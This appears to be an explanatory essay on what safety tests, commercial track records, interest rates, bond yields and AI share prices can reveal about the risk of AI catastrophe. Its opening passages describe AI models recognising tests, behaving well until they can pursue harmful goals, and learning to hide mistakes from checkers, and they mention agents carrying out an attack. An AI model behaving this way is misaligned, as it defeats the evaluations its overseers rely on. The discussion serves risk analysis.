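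The test is much less useful if a dangerous AI model can recognise it. Models can sometimes tell a test from real use, for example because the situation looks artificial or resembles tests in their training data. A model with harmful goals could behave well until it had an opportunity to act on them. If such a model passed 85% of the time instead of 30%, a pass would lower the probability of catastrophe only from 16% to about 15%.

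Researchers are looking for tests that are harder to fool. They can try to read a model's goals from its internal calculations instead of relying on its behaviour. To test these methods, one team can train a model to have a hidden goal and ask another team to find it. Success would be encouraging, but a planted goal may be easier to find than one that developed by accident.

Reliable products are also some evidence of safety, but less than they may seem. An AI agent that carries out millions of tasks as its users intended shows that its developers can teach it to follow instructions, at least in ordinary circumstances. AI is more likely to be safe if developers can do this. If products this reliable had a 90% chance of appearing when AI is safe and a 75% chance when it is catastrophic, their appearance would raise the odds of safety from 4:1 to nearly 5:1.

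Commercial success isn't stronger evidence of safety just because developers fix the faults they can see. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and 95 of them cause mistakes in everyday use. The other five have no effect unless the model gets a chance to take control of something important. Customers complain about the 95, and the company fixes them all. The product then seems almost perfect, but it still has the five faults that could cause a catastrophe. Fixing the visible faults might also remove some of the hidden ones, if they have a common cause, but it might teach the model to hide its mistakes from the people who check its work.

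### Do companies learn to make AI safer by selling it?

Many AI developers think the record of their products is more valuable than this, because selling AI lets them learn. A company that releases weaker systems first can find their faults while the harm is limited, and use what it learns to make later systems safer. OpenAI calls this approach *iterative deployment*. It also gives governments, businesses and the public time to adapt, which they would not have if a laboratory developed AI in secret and released it only when it was extremely powerful.

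Real use can reveal faults that a laboratory would almost certainly miss. If a fault appears once in a million tasks, a laboratory that runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it. In a product that performs 100 million tasks a day, the fault will appear about 100 times daily. A long, clean commercial record is strong evidence against faults of this kind, because each task is a separate test.

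Aviation became much safer in this way, even as airlines carried many more people. In 1954, two of de Havilland's Comet airliners broke up in flight. Engineers put a Comet's body in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked. They found that the pressure changes of ordinary flights weakened the metal, and manufacturers designed later airliners to withstand them. Many other such investigations also helped make flying safer. An investor in the 1950s who judged the future of flying from its accidents would have been too pessimistic.

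But engineers could learn from aircraft accidents because a crash was obvious, it destroyed only one aircraft, and the same physics applied to the next airliner. Many AI faults are similar. When an agent deletes a customer's files, the mistake is obvious and its developer can change its training. After an AI catastrophe, though, people might not get a second attempt. The most capable systems may also behave in ways that weaker ones never did, since no one can observe what a system would do with a chance to take control until it has one.

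Learning from use can also be slow. Scientists eventually learned that cigarettes were deadly from the millions of people who smoked them, but cancer took decades to develop, so many people had already been smoking for years by then. AI companies release new models every few months. If a harm took even three years to become visible, a company would have built several generations of more powerful models before it learned what was wrong with the first.

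Another problem is that the lessons people learn from one disaster may not prevent the next. After each banking crisis, researchers and regulators looked for warning signs in whatever had caused it. After the savings and loan crisis they focused on deposits that banks obtained through brokers, and after 2008 on income from activities other than lending. Meiselman and colleagues found that each measure predicted losses well in the crisis that prompted it but not in the others. Banks with a lot of non-lending income did badly in the financial crisis but somewhat better than others in 2023. Similarly, training AI agents not to hack other companies may do little to prevent a model from manipulating its own developers.

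The disagreement is therefore largely about whether dangerous AI will cause small failures before large ones. If it does, gradual release gives companies the warnings they need, and a long commercial record becomes more reassuring as they act on those warnings. But if dangerous models behave well while they are weak, the record could look just as good until a catastrophe.

The accidents of 2026 partly support the more hopeful view. The attack by OpenAI's agents was arguably the medium-sized warning Christiano feared companies might never get, and OpenAI later paused training and shelved a model. An optimist can say the company learned from its mistakes before anybody died, but those agents left evidence that investigators could find, and a more capable system might not leave any.

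## Do interest rates show what investors expect of AI?

Long-term interest rates depend partly on what people expect over the next 10 or 30 years, so economists have studied them for clues about future AI systems, which sales figures and accident records don't cover. These clues are hard to interpret because people who expect AI to make them rich and people who expect it to kill them both have little reason to save.

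### Why riches and extinction would both raise rates

The *real interest rate* is the interest rate minus inflation. A lender who earns 5% a year while prices rise by 3% becomes about 2% better off. Anyone can observe real interest rates in the market for inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that advanced AI should raise this rate whether it goes well or badly. The paper considers AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or causes human extinction. People who expected the boom would rather spend a dollar now than later, when they would be rich. People who expected extinction would also rather spend it now, because they would not be alive to spend it later. Both groups would save less and try to borrow more, so borrowers would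 have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

Economists call the formula behind this argument the *Ramsey rule*. With the hazard rate as a separate term, it is

r = ρ + θg + h

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the yearly growth of consumption and h is the hazard rate of extinction. Impatience, ρ, is how strongly people prefer to consume now simply because it is sooner. The wish to smooth consumption, θ, is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1, people who are 2% richer value an extra dollar about 2% less.

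With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, θ of 1 and no danger, the real rate is 3%. A hazard rate of 2% raises it to 5%. A woman who lends $100 for a year in this economy wants $1 for waiting and about $2 because she will be richer and need the money less. She wants another $2 because there is a 2% chance that nobody will be alive to repay her, so she asks for about $105 in total. She would ask for the same amount if growth were 4% and there were no danger.

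Growth of 30% would raise the real interest rate to 31%. In the Effective Altruism Forum post where they first made the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates had never gone above 5% in their data.

Nobody is certain that such growth is coming, and doubt greatly reduces the effect. If people think there is a 50% chance that within 30 years AI will either kill them or make them so rich that money is useless, a payment due in 30 years is worth half as much to them as it otherwise would be. That adds about 2.3 percentage points to the 30-year rate. A 10% chance adds only about 0.35 points. Investors who were confident that AI would soon transform or end the world should push rates up visibly. But if they all put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, the effect could easily go unnoticed.

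### What long-term rates have shown so far

The theory holds only if real rates rise when people expect faster growth. To test this, Chow and colleagues collected yields on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real rates were high, growth tended to be faster over the next ten years. They also used professional forecasts from 89 countries and found that real rates were higher where and when forecasters expected more growth. To look for cause and effect, they studied unexpected waves of valuable patents, which raise growth expectations for reasons mostly unrelated to interest rates, and found that real rates rose then too.

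This evidence is weaker than the number of countries suggests. The United States has issued inflation-linked bonds only since 1997, so there are few separate ten-year periods to compare. Other recent studies find little relationship between growth and real rates, or even a negative one.

There is almost no direct evidence that fear of extinction raises interest rates, but some studies show how people behave when they expect to live longer or die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also found that during the Cold War, Americans who thought nuclear war was likely saved less, though Chow and colleagues think these studies have severe limitations.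 A person can respond to such fears without changing the interest rate, because plenty of other people are still willing to lend.

In their original post, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit. Ajeya Cotra, who studies when advanced AI might arrive, had estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040. If money became useless once it arrived, her forecast alone should have added nearly four percentage points to an 18-year rate at the end of 2022. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the time, so investors either did not share her forecast or had not acted on it.

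*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) calls a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds with AGI being developed in the next 20 years". But a one-year rate depends on what people expect over the next year. Investors who were sure that AI would transform the economy in 2040 could still lend at 1.2% in 2023. The 30-year rate of 1.6% is better evidence, because a 30-year loan made in 2023 runs until 2053.

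Long-term real rates have risen since then, and the 30-year rate was around 2.5% in 2025. If the rise of 0.9 percentage points were entirely due to AI, it could mean either that investors expected growth to be 0.9 points faster, or that the chance they saw of extinction or limitless wealth within 30 years had gone from zero to about 23%.

Interest rates could also have risen for reasons unrelated to what investors expect of AI. The US government borrowed about $1.8 trillion in its 2025 financial year, and a government that borrows more has to compete harder for savings. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its short-term rate by more than five points in 2022 and 2023 and reduced its bond holdings. AI companies and their suppliers also need savings to build data centres, and their demand would push rates up even if every investor thought AI would never be more than a useful tool.

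These other influences can be large. At the end of 2022, the ten-year real rate was 1.6% in the United States and −0.2% in Britain. Extinction would affect both countries equally, so fear of it can't explain the gap of 1.8 percentage points. Part of the gap exists because British bonds are linked to a different price index, but the full gap is about five times the effect that a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years should have on the 30-year rate.

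### Bond yields when companies release new models

A bond's *yield* is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding the bond until it is repaid. Yields change daily, so economists can try to isolate AI's influence by studying how yields move around AI news. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) did this for 15 release dates of major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They compared US bond yields 15 trading days before each release with yields 15 trading days after it.

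Yields on long-term bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points around the typical model release. The falls usually began a few days beforehand, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. Yields on inflation-linked and corporate bonds fell similarly. Andrews and Farboodi then repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. In the revised version of their paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), random dates produced a change in the 30-year yield as large as the one around actual releases only about 4% of the time.

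However, yields moved about as much around releases as at other times, but more often downwards. Andrews and Farboodi had expected larger movements in both directions, since some releases should have been better than investors hoped and others worse. The result is also weaker in 2024 than in 2023.

By the Ramsey rule, lower yields mean that investors expected slower growth or thought that extreme outcomes, which Andrews and Farboodi call "doom" and "bliss", were less likely. In their model, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.21 percentage points, or 3.12 points over all 15 releases. If investors instead changed only their growth forecasts, they lowered expected growth by a total of 3.12 points if θ is 1, or 0.62 points if θ is 5. The first version of the paper reported a smaller effect because it mistakenly used results from a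 different period.

These totals are implausibly large. With a real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022, the Ramsey rule allows a hazard rate of at most 1.6%, even if people had no impatience and expected no growth. The hazard rate could not have fallen by 3.12 points unless investors kept raising it again between releases. Long-term real rates did rise by almost a point over those two years. Adding up the falls also counts some days twice, because the periods around the releases overlap. Together, these periods cover roughly two-thirds of trading days in 2023 and 2024.

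The new models may have disappointed investors, but they did not disappoint forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Around the typical release, these forecasters came to expect a modest form of general AI sooner, although their forecasts for a more demanding form did not clearly change. Another possibility is that better AI makes the US government less likely to default by raising expected tax revenue. In that case, government yields should have fallen further than corporate ones, but Andrews and Farboodi found no significant change in the gap between the two.

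Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, puts the cumulative fall at about 1.5 percentage points, when long-term yields averaged around 4.25%. He noticed that almost all the models in the sample were *closed*, meaning their developers kept the weights secret. He added more *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, from companies including Meta and Mistral. His expanded sample had 24 closed and 23 open models and ran from late 2022 to 2025.

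The 30-year yield fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models, depending on the calculation, but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. When Björkegren combined all 47 models, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The rises around open releases are less certain than the falls around closed ones, and in some of his tests they could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups is more reliable.

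Danger and growth could explain the difference between open and closed releases equally well. Criminals can remove the safeguards from an open model, so investors might think open releases make catastrophe more likely. Open models are also cheaper and more companies can use them, so investors might expect more growth. Björkegren also suggests that businesses may borrow to build their own systems around open models, which would raise yields even if nobody's view of the distant future changed. Inflation explains part of the pattern, since investors expected more of it around open releases and less around closed ones. Yields on inflation-linked bonds moved only about half as much as ordinary yields.

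Björkegren also compared better models with worse ones, and Chinese open models with others, but neither distinction explained the pattern. Since open and closed models use much the same technology, yields were probably not mainly tracking how powerful AI had become.

### When AI might lower rates instead

Uncertainty can reverse the prediction that AI raises rates. People save more when they don't know whether they will be rich or poor, because money is worth most to them if things go badly. Economists call this *precautionary saving*. If θ is 1, they account for it by subtracting half the variance of growth from the Ramsey rule. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far growth typically differs from its average. A standard deviation of 20% gives a variance of 0.2², or 4%, which lowers the real rate by two points and cancels the effect of two points of extra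 growth.

The same reasoning applies to a catastrophe that some people survive. In the earlier example, a 2% yearly chance of extinction raised the interest rate by two points. A 2% yearly chance that everyone's income would halve would instead lower the rate by about two points, because savings would be twice as valuable if that happened, provided bonds still paid out. But an AI catastrophe could also leave survivors unable to enforce debts, and lenders would want compensation for that risk, which would push yields up again. Investors could therefore be equally worried about two kinds of catastrophe whose effects on the interest rate cancel out.

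Displacement could also make people save. In the economy described earlier, AI doubled output but reduced workers' income from $60 to $20. Workers who expected this would value a future dollar about three times as much as a dollar today, so they would save even at very low rates. Owners, whose income rose from $40 to $180, would want to borrow against their future wealth. Chow and colleagues argue that owners would largely determine the rate, because wealthier people have more influence on asset prices. But owners can push rates up only if they can borrow, and a bank may not lend against profits from AI that does not exist yet.

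The economist Caleb Maresca has built models with opposite results. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will take over all human work and that richer households will control more of the AI. In its main case, a household that owns 10% more capital when the AI arrives receives 10% more AI labour, so households compete to build up capital beforehand. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% if wealth does not affect who controls the AI.

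Rates rise even though people save more, because someone who lends money gives up capital that might have earned a share of the AI. Suppose that $100 of machinery earns $3 a year and would bring its owner AI labour worth $70 if transformative AI arrived. If there is a 10% chance that it arrives this year, the machinery's expected return is $10 ($3 plus 10% of $70), so the owner will not lend the $100 for less than 10%. Competing to save more leaves households worse off, because nobody gains a larger share when everybody saves more.

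Maresca assumes that every household believes forecasts by Cotra and Metaculus, though he accepts that most probably don't. Actual rates have been far below 10%, so his model is better evidence of what would happen if people took those forecasts seriously than of what they believe now.

In Maresca's 2026 model, people differ in ways that affect how they value risky and safe investments. Economic growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The *equity premium*, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe loans, rises from 6% to over 20%. The effect on yields is small but negative for both short and long bonds. These figures come from the paper's abstract, as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. If Maresca is right, rates can be low even when investors expect enormous changes from AI.

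The writer Nicholas Decker raises another objection in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, published on Marginal Revolution, the blog of the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok. Decker points out that growth brings better products as well as more of the old ones. Someone who expected AI to produce a drug that added 20 healthy years to her life might save as much as possible to buy it, because extra money would still be useful to her even when she was rich. Chow and colleagues accept that new products could weaken or remove the link between growth and interest rates, but add that the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

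Chow and colleagues quote Cowen's "Third Law", that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong". They attribute this mainly to poor measurement, which inflation-linked bonds partly solve. But we can't tell from those bonds which of Maresca's models is closer to the truth.

Professional investors disagree too. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* argues that AI could lower real rates for some years even if it eventually speeds up growth, partly because worried people would save more and investors would worry less about government debt. PIMCO manages bonds for its clients, who would benefit if rates fell. Kevin Warsh, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to be "structurally disinflationary", according to the financial newsletter Blockworks. Lower inflation would reduce ordinary interest rates, but not necessarily real ones.

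### Have traders considered extinction at all?

All these models assume that someone with enough money has thought about the danger and acted on it. Ordinary savers do not have to, because professional traders who foresaw a change could move rates on their own. But traders have much less reason to act on a forecast of extinction than on a forecast of growth.

A trader who expects faster growth can bet that bond prices will fall. If she is right, rates rise and she profits. If she makes the same bet because she expects extinction, and it comes without warning, she collects nothing. She can profit only if other investors come to fear extinction beforehand and rates rise while the market is still open. Chow and colleagues estimated that investors who correctly predicted a rise in rates could make more than $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone. Investors therefore have a strong incentive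 to correct a mistaken growth forecast, but little incentive to correct a mistaken forecast of sudden extinction.

Fund managers also have to keep their clients. A manager who gave up 2% a year to prepare for a catastrophe in 2045 would look incompetent for years, and her clients would probably leave long before anyone knew whether she was right. Low rates are therefore weak evidence that traders have examined the danger and found it small, since they may have left it out of their pricing.

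Andrews and Farboodi offer some evidence that bond traders pay attention to AI, since yields moved in a consistent direction around closed releases. But traders might react because they expect AI to affect inflation, investment or government revenue over the next few years, without considering extinction.

### Why a rate cannot separate hope from fear

Even if traders had considered every possibility, the same interest rate could result from very different beliefs. Each economy in the table has impatience of 1% and θ of 1. The fourth column covers influences outside the formula, such as government borrowing and precautionary saving.

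| What investors expect | Growth | Hazard rate | Other influences | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth with serious danger | 2% | 2% | 0 | 5% |
| Faster growth without danger | 4% | 0% | 0 | 5% |
| Ordinary growth without danger, but heavy government borrowing | 2% | 0% | +2 points | 5% |
| Faster growth with serious danger, but many anxious savers | 4% | 2% | −2 points | 5% |

Economists can use other information to narrow down these explanations. If professional forecasters still expected 2% growth, the second and fourth rows would be less likely. If rates had risen only in countries with large deficits, government borrowing would be a better explanation than extinction, which would threaten lenders everywhere. But economists have no independent measure of the hazard rate investors expect, so they would have to estimate it from the part of the rise in rates that the other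 explanations don't account for. If they misjudged the effect of government debt by one percentage point, their estimate of the hazard rate would also be off by one point. Over 30 years, a hazard rate of 1% a year instead of zero means about a 26% chance of extinction.

Andrews and Farboodi point out that comparing risky investments with safe ones could help to separate a change in ordinary growth from a change in the chance of an extreme outcome. But the comparison could not show whether investors expected doom or bliss, because they would pay the same price for a bond in either case. A bond is worthless to someone who is dead and almost worthless to someone who already has everything.

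## What can AI share prices reveal about catastrophe?

Although shares seem better suited than bonds to separating investors' hope for a good AI transition from their fear of catastrophe, an AI company's share price combines both, and their effects can cancel out. Hope should raise the price because a good transition could make shareholders very rich, and fear should lower it because a catastrophe would leave them with nothing.

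### One price and three unknowns

Suppose a company pays its shareholders D a year, its payments grow at a steady rate g, and investors discount them at the rate r. A catastrophe, with hazard rate h, would end the payments forever. By year t, the yearly payment has grown by a factor of e^(gt). The chance that no catastrophe has happened by then is e^(−ht), and investors mark the payment down by e^(−rt). Multiplying these gives e^(−(r + h − g)t), and adding up all the future payments gives

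Price = D/(r + h − g)

A rise in danger therefore lowers the price by the same amount as an equal rise in the discount rate or an equal fall in growth. In each row of the table, the price is 16.7 times the yearly payment.

| Discount rate | Growth | Hazard rate | Chance of catastrophe within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 6% | 2% | 45% |
| 8% | 4% | 2% | 45% |
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 78% |

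An investor who sees a price of 16.7 times the payment learns only that r + h − g is 6%. To work out the hazard rate, the investor would need to know the company's long-run growth to within about a percentage point, and nobody can forecast an AI company that accurately. The formula treats payments as continuous. If the company paid once a year, the price in the second row would be about 16.0 times the payment, but the investor would have the same problem.

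The price can even rise when the danger increases. Suppose investors start from the first row, and then a new model proves much more capable than they expected. They raise their growth forecast from 4% to 7% and their hazard rate from zero to 2%. The price rises from 16.7 to 20 times the payment, because the extra growth raises it more than the added danger lowers it.

The hazard rate may also not be constant, since most of the danger could come in a few years of the AI transition. If there were a 10% chance of catastrophe in exactly five years and no danger at any other time, the share would lose 10% of the value of its payments after year five. In the first row, those payments make up 74% of the price, so the price would fall by 7.4%. Even if all of a company's profits lay in the distant future, its price would fall by no more than 10%. Anthropic's shares moved by more than 10% on November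 30. The effect of even this large a risk on a share price would be hard to distinguish from the fall in an ordinary bad week.

### The case against forecasting from share prices

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, call the attempt "simply futile". They wrote the post as an appendix to their argument that interest rates are a better guide. Their main reason is that AI companies can earn large profits only if advanced AI turns out to be safe. Investors who expect an imminent catastrophe have no reason to bid up AI shares, so a low price might mean that investors expect little from AI or that they expect it to cause a catastrophe.

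A high share price can also be consistent with very different estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a share will be worth $200 if AI is powerful and safe, $50 if it disappoints and nothing after a catastrophe. Ignoring discounting, an investor who gives these outcomes probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% would pay $90 for the share. An investor who gives them probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40% would also pay $90, despite thinking a catastrophe is four times as likely.

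Chow and colleagues add that AI companies might not keep the profits even if all goes well. One reason was OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which it has since dropped. Another is that a government might take over a company that developed a transformative system. Competition could also limit what the companies keep. Halperin told Fortune in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic might end up like Uber and Lyft, which make money but much less than Google or Apple do (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

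It is also hard to know which shares to watch. When Chow and colleagues wrote, the leading AI laboratories were private, so share indices might not have moved much even if investors had expected OpenAI to transform the economy within a year. This objection is weaker now that anyone can buy shares in Anthropic, although OpenAI is still private.

Their last reason is that faster growth raises interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today. Without any danger, the discount rate under the Ramsey rule from the previous section is ρ + θg. If a company's payments grow at the same rate as the economy, its price is D/(ρ + (θ − 1)g). With impatience (ρ) of 1% and θ of 2, if growth rises from 2% to 5%, the discount rate rises from 5% to 11% and the price falls from 33 to 17 times the payment. If θ is 1, growth doesn't affect the price, and if θ is below 1, faster growth raises it. (The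 post gives these conditions the other way round, apparently by mistake.) Economists disagree about the size of θ, so they disagree about whether a forecast of explosive growth should make shares in general more or less expensive.

Halperin said shares are "a giant pain in the butt because they reflect many different things". For example, they moved in different directions after Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared in early September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence. On the next trading day, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%, and shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%. Nvidia's shares fell 2%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that traders sell Nvidia to raise money for companies more closely tied to OpenAI. He also noted that Astra had put OpenAI ahead of its rivals for the first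 time in about a year. Investors could therefore have bought CoreWeave because they expected OpenAI to win customers from Anthropic, without believing Huang's claim.

The best reply to Chow and colleagues is to compare AI shares with other shares. A reader of their post pointed out that higher interest rates lower both, so the comparison removes much of that problem. Another reader, replying to *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, argued that investors who expected transformative growth soon would probably expect chip makers to be unusually profitable, whatever happened to shares in general. If so, a rise in chip makers' shares relative to others is some evidence that investors expect more from AI. The evidence is rough because nobody can observe what Nvidia would be worth if investors expected no further progress.

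Chow and colleagues' preference for interest rates is also open to question. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* also argues that traders could not enjoy the winnings from a bet on imminent transformative AI (the EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, is the idea that prices reflect what investors know). That argument weakens both interest rates and share prices as evidence about extinction. But share prices may still show whether investors expect AI companies to make money over the next few years, when investors could enjoy the gains.

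### Why extinction hardly changes relative prices

Comparing AI shares with other shares reveals much less about catastrophe than about progress, because extinction would end every company's payments. If an AI company and a supermarket chain both grow by 4% a year, and the discount rate is 10%, both are worth 16.7 times their yearly payment. Adding a 2% yearly hazard rate for extinction lowers both to 12.5 times, so both share prices fall by a quarter and the ratio between them stays the same.

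The risk of extinction has some effect on relative prices if the AI company grows faster than the supermarket, because more of its value lies in the distant future. If the AI company grows at 6% and the supermarket at 3%, then without this risk they are worth 25 and 14.3 times their payments, so the AI company's multiple is 1.75 times the supermarket's. A hazard rate of 2% lowers the multiples to 16.7 and 11.1, and the ratio to 1.5. But the ratio would also fall to 1.5 if investors saw no danger and lowered their growth forecast for the AI company from 6% to 5.3%. And if the discount rate rose by two points for a reason unrelated to extinction, both multiples would be the same as with the 2% hazard rate.

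Comparing shares with bonds does not solve the problem either. Barro (2005), in *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, modelled an economy with two sorts of disaster. In one, output halves but people keep their property. In the other, the world ends; Barro's examples are all-out nuclear war and an asteroid collision. The model's main results for yearly chances of 1% are as follows.

| Danger | Share price divided by yearly earnings | Return on safe loans | Extra return on shares |
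|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 9.3% | 0.1 points |
| 1% chance that output halves | 24.7 | 2.6% | 3.4 points |
| The same, plus a 1% chance of the end of the world | 19.6 | 3.6% | 3.4 points |

People who fear that output will halve save more, as the previous section explained. They prefer safe loans but also buy more shares, and in Barro's main case this pushes share prices up. People who fear the end of the world save less, so share prices fall. Shares and safe loans would be equally useless if the world ended, so investors have no reason to switch between them. The return on both rises by one percentage point, and the equity premium stays the same.

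The two dangers can therefore cancel out in share prices. By Barro's formula, a 1% yearly chance that output halves, combined with a 2.9% yearly chance that the world ends, would bring the price back to 14.0 times earnings, the same as in an economy without any danger. Yet the world would have a nearly 60% chance of ending within 30 years. The equity premium would still be 3.4 points, from which an economist could detect the chance that output halves, but not the chance that the world ends. In the model, the chance that the world ends affects prices exactly as greater impatience does, so no comparison of shares and bonds could distinguish it from impatience.

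Extinction also has the same effect on share prices as a complete loss of property rights. Investors in Russian shares before 1917 would have paid the same for a given chance of confiscation as for an equal chance of extinction. So even if an investor managed to measure the hazard rate implied by AI share prices, they would not know whether other investors feared extinction or nationalisation.

Barro tried to infer changing fears from prices. American share prices fell relative to earnings early in both world wars and the Korean War, and real interest rates were also low. His model can explain both facts if war raises both the chance that output halves and the chance of the end of the world or a general default, but not if it raises only one. If the first yearly chance rose from 1% to 1.5% and the second from zero to 2.5%, the price-earnings ratio would fall from 24.7 to 19.4 and the safe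 interest rate from 2.6% to 1.8%. Barro thought the 2.5% more likely to reflect fear of default than of the end of the world. But he chose these numbers to fit the facts, and wrote that a proper test would need separate estimates of each danger over time. He considered using the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks the world is to disaster, but rejected it because he thought ideology heavily influenced its settings.

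Economists can check estimates of survivable disasters against history, but they can't do the same for extinction. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, counted 60 episodes in 35 countries in which output per person fell by between 15% and 64%. That is a chance of about 1.7% per country per year. Barro and Ursua (2011), in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, extended the records to 40 countries and argued that changes in the chance of disaster help to explain why share prices are so volatile.

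### AI shares as insurance against losing a job

Displacement should affect relative prices more than extinction would, because it would hurt most people while some AI companies prospered. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), investors pay extra for AI shares as a *hedge*, an investment that pays most in the circumstances its owner fears. Here, those circumstances are AI taking over the investors' work.

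The model has a typical household that invests in shares and a separate group that owns private AI capital, such as founders' stakes and companies that do not exist yet. Each year there is a small chance of a *singularity*, a sudden and dramatic improvement in AI. If people survive it, the whole economy's consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share of that consumption halves, so the household consumes 75% of what it did before. Listed AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Because total dividends also grow by 50%, AI dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other dividends grow by 20%.

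The household values those payments highly because it has become poorer. The model assumes that people dislike risk enough to value an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much when their consumption falls by a quarter. Each dollar of AI dividends before the singularity becomes $3.20 afterwards, and each of those dollars matters 3.2 times as much, so the household values the dividend about ten times as highly. It values dividends from other shares just under four times as highly.

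The next table gives the price-dividend ratios that result.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

If a singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year and cannot cause extinction, AI shares are twice as expensive as other shares. If one singularity in five ends in extinction, they are only 1.7 times as expensive, because no investor would then be alive to benefit from the insurance they provide. If every singularity ended in extinction, both kinds of share would trade at about 8.6 times dividends.

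A shrinking premium could therefore mean that investors had become less worried about losing their jobs or more worried about extinction. The second and fourth rows have almost the same prices, but people face no extinction risk in the second and a 0.2% chance of extinction each year in the fourth, or about 6% over 30 years. In both rows, the chance of a singularity that people survive is 0.8% a year, and AI shares are useful as insurance only if such a singularity happens.

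The premium could also shrink for reasons unrelated to how safe AI is. In the model, AI shares are expensive because the household can't buy the private AI capital that displaces it. Now that Anthropic has listed, investors can buy some of that capital, so they may be less willing to overpay for an older AI company as a substitute. Investors who expected the government to tax AI owners and compensate everyone else would also have less need for AI shares as insurance.

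It is also unclear whether real AI shares carry such a premium. The paper notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015. But many Nasdaq companies have little to do with AI, many S&P 500 companies depend on it, and part of the gap reflects faster earnings growth. Investors who never thought about displacement would still pay more for AI shares if they expected higher profits.

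AI agents wrote most of *Hedging the Singularity*. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, supplied an outline and a set of tests, and agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 derived the results and drafted and revised the text. In his own preface, Chen says the paper is largely correct but lists several errors. For example, the agents treated consumption after extinction as zero, when it would be cleaner to leave it undefined, and they overlooked relevant research, including Andrews and Farboodi's study of bond yields.

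The most serious error is in Proposition 3. According to Proposition 3, people who can't insure themselves against displacement will choose to block AI development if they dislike risk enough, even when it would make society richer overall. This is incorrect as written because the proposition includes extinction risk. Chen says it would hold without that risk, blames his own instructions, and adds that the agents assigned to find faults should have caught the error. The mistake doesn't affect the price-dividend ratios above, which do follow from the model's pricing equation. But those ratios still depend on invented assumptions, such as the halving of the household's share, and the model breaks down under more extreme ones. If a singularity made the economy ten times as large but left the household with a twentieth of its former share, demand for AI shares would exceed supply at any finite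 price.

### Do investors demand a reward for AI risk?

A more direct approach is to look for AI risk in past share returns. If that risk is systematic, investors should demand a higher return from the shares most exposed to it. Shen (2026) tested this in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* using articles from *The Wall Street Journal*.

Of 387,051 articles published between 2016 and 2025, 7,787 contained both an AI-related term and a risk-related term. A computer program grouped the words in these articles into 18 topics, and Shen kept the 14 that dealt with real AI risks. Shen then used similarity of language to match the topics to the seven categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI. This produced a daily measure of news coverage for four categories: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.

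Next, Shen estimated how each share's daily returns moved with unexpected changes in coverage, and checked whether the most sensitive shares earned more in the following month. Only misinformation gave consistent results. The fifth of shares most sensitive to it earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive fifth, after adjusting for ordinary influences such as company size. A second test used all the shares to estimate the extra return for exposure to each risk. For misinformation, this return was positive and statistically significant in all 30 versions of the test. For the other three categories, it was not significant in any version.

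The result may have little to do with misinformation. The measure comes from part of a single topic, which is mostly about elections, government policy and the regulation of AI. It peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders on AI. Shen therefore interprets it as a measure of how clear AI policy is. On this reading, the sensitive companies do well when the rules become clearer and badly when the rules are uncertain, so investors want a higher return for owning them.

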